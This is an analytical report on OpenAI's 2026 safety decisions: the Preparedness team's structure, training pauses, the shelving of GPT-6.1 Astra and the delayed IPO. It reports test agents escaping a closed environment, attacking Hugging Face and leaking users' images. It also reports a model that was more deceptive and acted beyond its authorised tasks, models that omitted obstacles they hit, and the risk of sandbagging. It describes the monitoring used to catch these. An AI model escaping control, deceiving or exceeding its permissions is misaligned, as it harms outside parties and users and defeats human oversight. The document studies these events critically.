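OpenAI could settle the narrow question of whether it broke up the team by publishing how many people worked mainly on Preparedness at the end of June and at the end of August, and who managed each of them. If most of them still share a manager below Jain, the Financial Times was wrong. If they now report to the managers of separate cyber and biology teams, the newspaper was right in substance, even if OpenAI still uses the old name for the group.

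A safety team's budget matters more than its name. The Superalignment team formally existed for ten months, but executives turned down its requests for compute. Preparedness tests also need compute, and money for outside experts and laboratory studies. It would help to know whether the three research leaders have their own budget or have to request resources from the managers of the models they are testing.

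The Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports should have named authors. Version 2 says who receives these reports but not who signs them. A signature from each subject leader would show who is responsible for cyber or biology, but someone also has to sign for dangers that span subjects, such as a model that deliberately fails its tests. OpenAI has not published the membership of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell whether the people judging the evidence are also responsible for shipping a model.

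Under OpenAI's written policy, the chief executive and the board can stop a release. Nobody outside the company knows how often the advisory group has recommended against a launch, or how often Altman or his delegate has gone ahead anyway. OpenAI promises to keep a record of the group's decisions and its reasons. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

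## The training slowdown and the postponed share sale

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training, shelved a model shortly before its planned release, and ruled out selling shares that year. It was short of chips and behind Anthropic at the time. These decisions are the strongest evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply put commerce ahead of safety. Outsiders can see only some of the times when the company slowed its own work, and they can't see how often its safety staff object to a release.

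### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the agents were looking for models and data that would help them complete the test. One of the two models they ran on was more advanced than anything OpenAI had released, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that had gone on sale on 9 July.

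Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July and moved to shut down. The company later acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

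Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models at about the same time, but those models already had internet access, by design or by mistake. As of mid-August, OpenAI's was the only one of these cases in which a model had escaped a closed test.

### What OpenAI stopped

In a post on 18 August explaining its response, OpenAI described a two-week training pause that it had already taken, which Kahn dates to late July. Some reports gave the impression that the company was only then beginning to slow down, including ABC News, which wrote that it "would pause" some training. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported Altman's remark that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. He called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

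In August OpenAI found a second reason to slow down. After testing Astra, an unreleased model, staff concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of the two thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced this the next day. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at that level, after the model had discovered previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. It had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

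| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of advanced models that could run code or reach the internet | Right after the Hugging Face attack | In stages, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Late July | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | In stages, with much of it still waiting on 18 August |
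| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use by the newest models | Announced on 25 September | Not yet resumed in late September |

TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) summed up the August changes as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. The resources OpenAI described were mostly computing power and engineering time. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work first access to its new secure systems, while many other Astra jobs waited. It also accepted that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% more computing power.

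OpenAI did not say how many people changed jobs. Anthropic, which announced its own pause on 1 September, said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI slowed work on its future models but kept selling its existing ones. Its product work and most of its research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

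Delaying a leading model was still expensive, and probably cost OpenAI much more than keeping its Sora video app open would have. In July, the month GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $33 billion to about $40 billion. If another strong model added the same $7 billion, each month of delay would cost roughly $580 million in sales, almost twenty times Sora's monthly loss. The actual cost may be lower, because some of July's growth would have come without a new model and customers who have to wait may still buy later.

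### How much choice OpenAI had

On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that didn't slow down. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raises the question of how much this threat influenced OpenAI. It came too late to have caused the first pause, which began in July, or the 7 August decision about Astra. It could have affected how much OpenAI announced on 18 August, or how long the company held back its largest training run.

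Pressure from inside the company came earlier. By the end of July, some OpenAI researchers had signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, one of them, Leo Gao, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." An employer that competes for a small number of researchers has a practical reason to listen to them, whether or not they are right.

OpenAI's own rules also required stronger safeguards for models at the Critical level. The company acted before it had confirmed that Astra was at that level, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the post that confirmed the level also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days before that post. So during the summer,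 it never had to hold back a model that it had officially placed at Critical.

OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement that Astra was safe to release. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, and a model can behave differently outside them. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities and warned customers that its new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which suggests that sales were not its only concern.

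Slowing down was riskier because OpenAI couldn't be sure that its competitors would follow. eWeek quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that a voluntary slowdown "worsens your positioning in the race". Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic first responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic announced its own pause less than two weeks later, though it had been moving engineers to security since April.

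Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the 2025 version of the Framework, called the pauses "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026). He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than each company deciding as it goes along. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when the new controls were good enough, so its August decisions are weak evidence of what it would do if a pause were less convenient.

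### The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite the August controls, an agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September during a test in which it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's Chinese report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it still stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months. It also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one, which meant losing at least some of the computing already done. ChatGPT and the API kept running.

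Micah Carroll, who explained the pause on X, had the title "RSI Preparedness Lead" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). His title is a small piece of evidence in the dispute over the Preparedness team, because it shows that OpenAI was still using the name in September. It does not show whether the people who did the work still had the same manager.

Three days after OpenAI announced the second pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

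This is better evidence than the training pauses, because GPT-6.1 was a product with a planned release month. It also partly answers whether OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch after they began reporting to the head of research. The company stopped one because of their tests, and Jain explained why. It is unclear whether she made the decision or announced one that Altman or Mark Chen had made.

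But the faults reported in GPT-6.1 would also have made it a bad product. A business that gives ChatGPT Work access to its files and programs is unlikely to want an agent that misleads it or does things it didn't authorise. OpenAI could have shelved the model for that commercial reason alone, and the reported test results don't show which motive led to the decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the shelving probably delayed OpenAI's next major release by weeks rather than several months. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them. OpenAI therefore seems to have required only that its new model behave about as well as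 the last one.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 supports this. The slowdown came at a bad time for the business because revenue was flat that autumn. A better model in October might have helped, but the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2 suggests a new release might not have been enough.

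### Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

In June, shortly after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). By the end of the month, Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company might wait because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. That report came three weeks before OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

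On 19 August, Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reported that an earlier date depended on continued growth.

In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. He said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI did not feel pressure to do so. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, connected his remarks to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and who publicly accused AI developers of moving too fast. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether the industry found it easier to talk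 about the distant future than about its present problems.

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, was more sceptical, noting that 2027 had been the likely date for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. The article places Friar's remark before the June report, but she made it about two months after the report. She still left a 2026 listing open a month after the Hugging Face attack and one day after OpenAI published its account of the slowdown, so the attack alone had evidently not ruled it out.

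Between her remark and Altman's interview, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at Critical, and Coxon's warning drew wide attention. In the month of the interview, OpenAI also set out to raise $30 billion from private investors, which reduced its need for a public sale. The timing therefore fits both a safety explanation and a financial one.

Direct reporting indicates that valuation mattered in June. It is a weaker explanation for September, when OpenAI was asking private investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more, well above the figure Altman had reportedly wanted. But that request didn't show that OpenAI could get such a valuation, and investors later forced it to accept a lower one.

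There is strong evidence that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's, but most of it comes from later months. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that compares OpenAI's quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion with Anthropic's of roughly $567 million. OpenAI's loss was almost 24 times as large. OpenAI told investors it expected revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

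OpenAI also lowered its revenue forecast at about the time Altman spoke. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that in September the company told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. This may explain why press reports that autumn gave both $50 billion and almost $70 billion. A company that had just lowered its revenue forecast would find it hard to persuade the public to buy its shares, regardless of how its models were progressing. Altman did not cite the revision as a reason for waiting when he spoke to Fortune.

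AI shares didn't fall sharply until the end of October, so market conditions can't explain a decision from early September, but they do help explain what happened next. According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), some investors reduced their commitments in the week of the fall, and OpenAI lowered its target by a third. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that the company had raised $11 billion by 7 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the start of December, the total was still about the same. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their firm's wealthy clients had shown interest.

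In September, OpenAI had enough private capital to wait before selling shares to the public, because its March funding round had left it with plenty of cash. That made waiting possible but wasn't a reason to wait. As the autumn round stalled, the company had more reason to turn to public investors, though it was less likely to get a good price from them.

Legal and regulatory risk may have contributed to the postponement, though no one at OpenAI is on record saying so. American law lets investors sue if a registration document leaves out something important. If OpenAI had published one in mid-September, it would have left out the second escape and the shelving of GPT-6.1, both of which became public within about two weeks. New laws were also possible. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the measures that American lawmakers proposed after the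 attacks. Landymore reports that investors worried about a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November.

Anthropic's models had also attacked outside systems, the company had also paused some training, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Anthropic still went public in November despite a weak market, raising at least $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion it had first expected. OpenAI's incidents may have been worse, and its losses were certainly larger, so the comparison can't show whether the incidents or the losses held OpenAI back.

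Most likely, the expected date moved to 2027 for financial reasons, and the events of August and September removed the remaining chance of an earlier listing. Altman's reason was probably genuine but incomplete, and the financial obstacles have become more important since then. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

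### When a safety failure is also a commercial risk

A safety failure can cost OpenAI money, so even a manager who cared only about revenue would want to prevent one. The release of private ChatGPT images harms the people in the pictures and also damages the product, because customers who let an agent read their email need to trust that it won't leak what it finds. An escape during testing can stop the training of the next model for weeks. Investors who can't estimate the damage from future incidents will offer less for the shares.

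In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to support international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Many safety researchers want such standards. If the standards applied to every developer, they would also serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company could pause without losing ground to Anthropic.

The motives would lead to different decisions when a failure would mainly hurt outsiders and nobody has noticed the danger yet. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor all training that involved tools. Monitoring all of it would have used scarce chips, and customers would have seen no difference. OpenAI began doing so only after its agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. A company protecting its reputation would behave this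 way, but so would engineers who had underestimated a risk and learned from an accident.

The August decision about Astra comes closer to separating the two. OpenAI could have kept the test results private while it checked them. Instead, it announced them within a day and paused some of the work. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering the Hugging Face attack, when concealing another dangerous model would have been an unusually large commercial risk.
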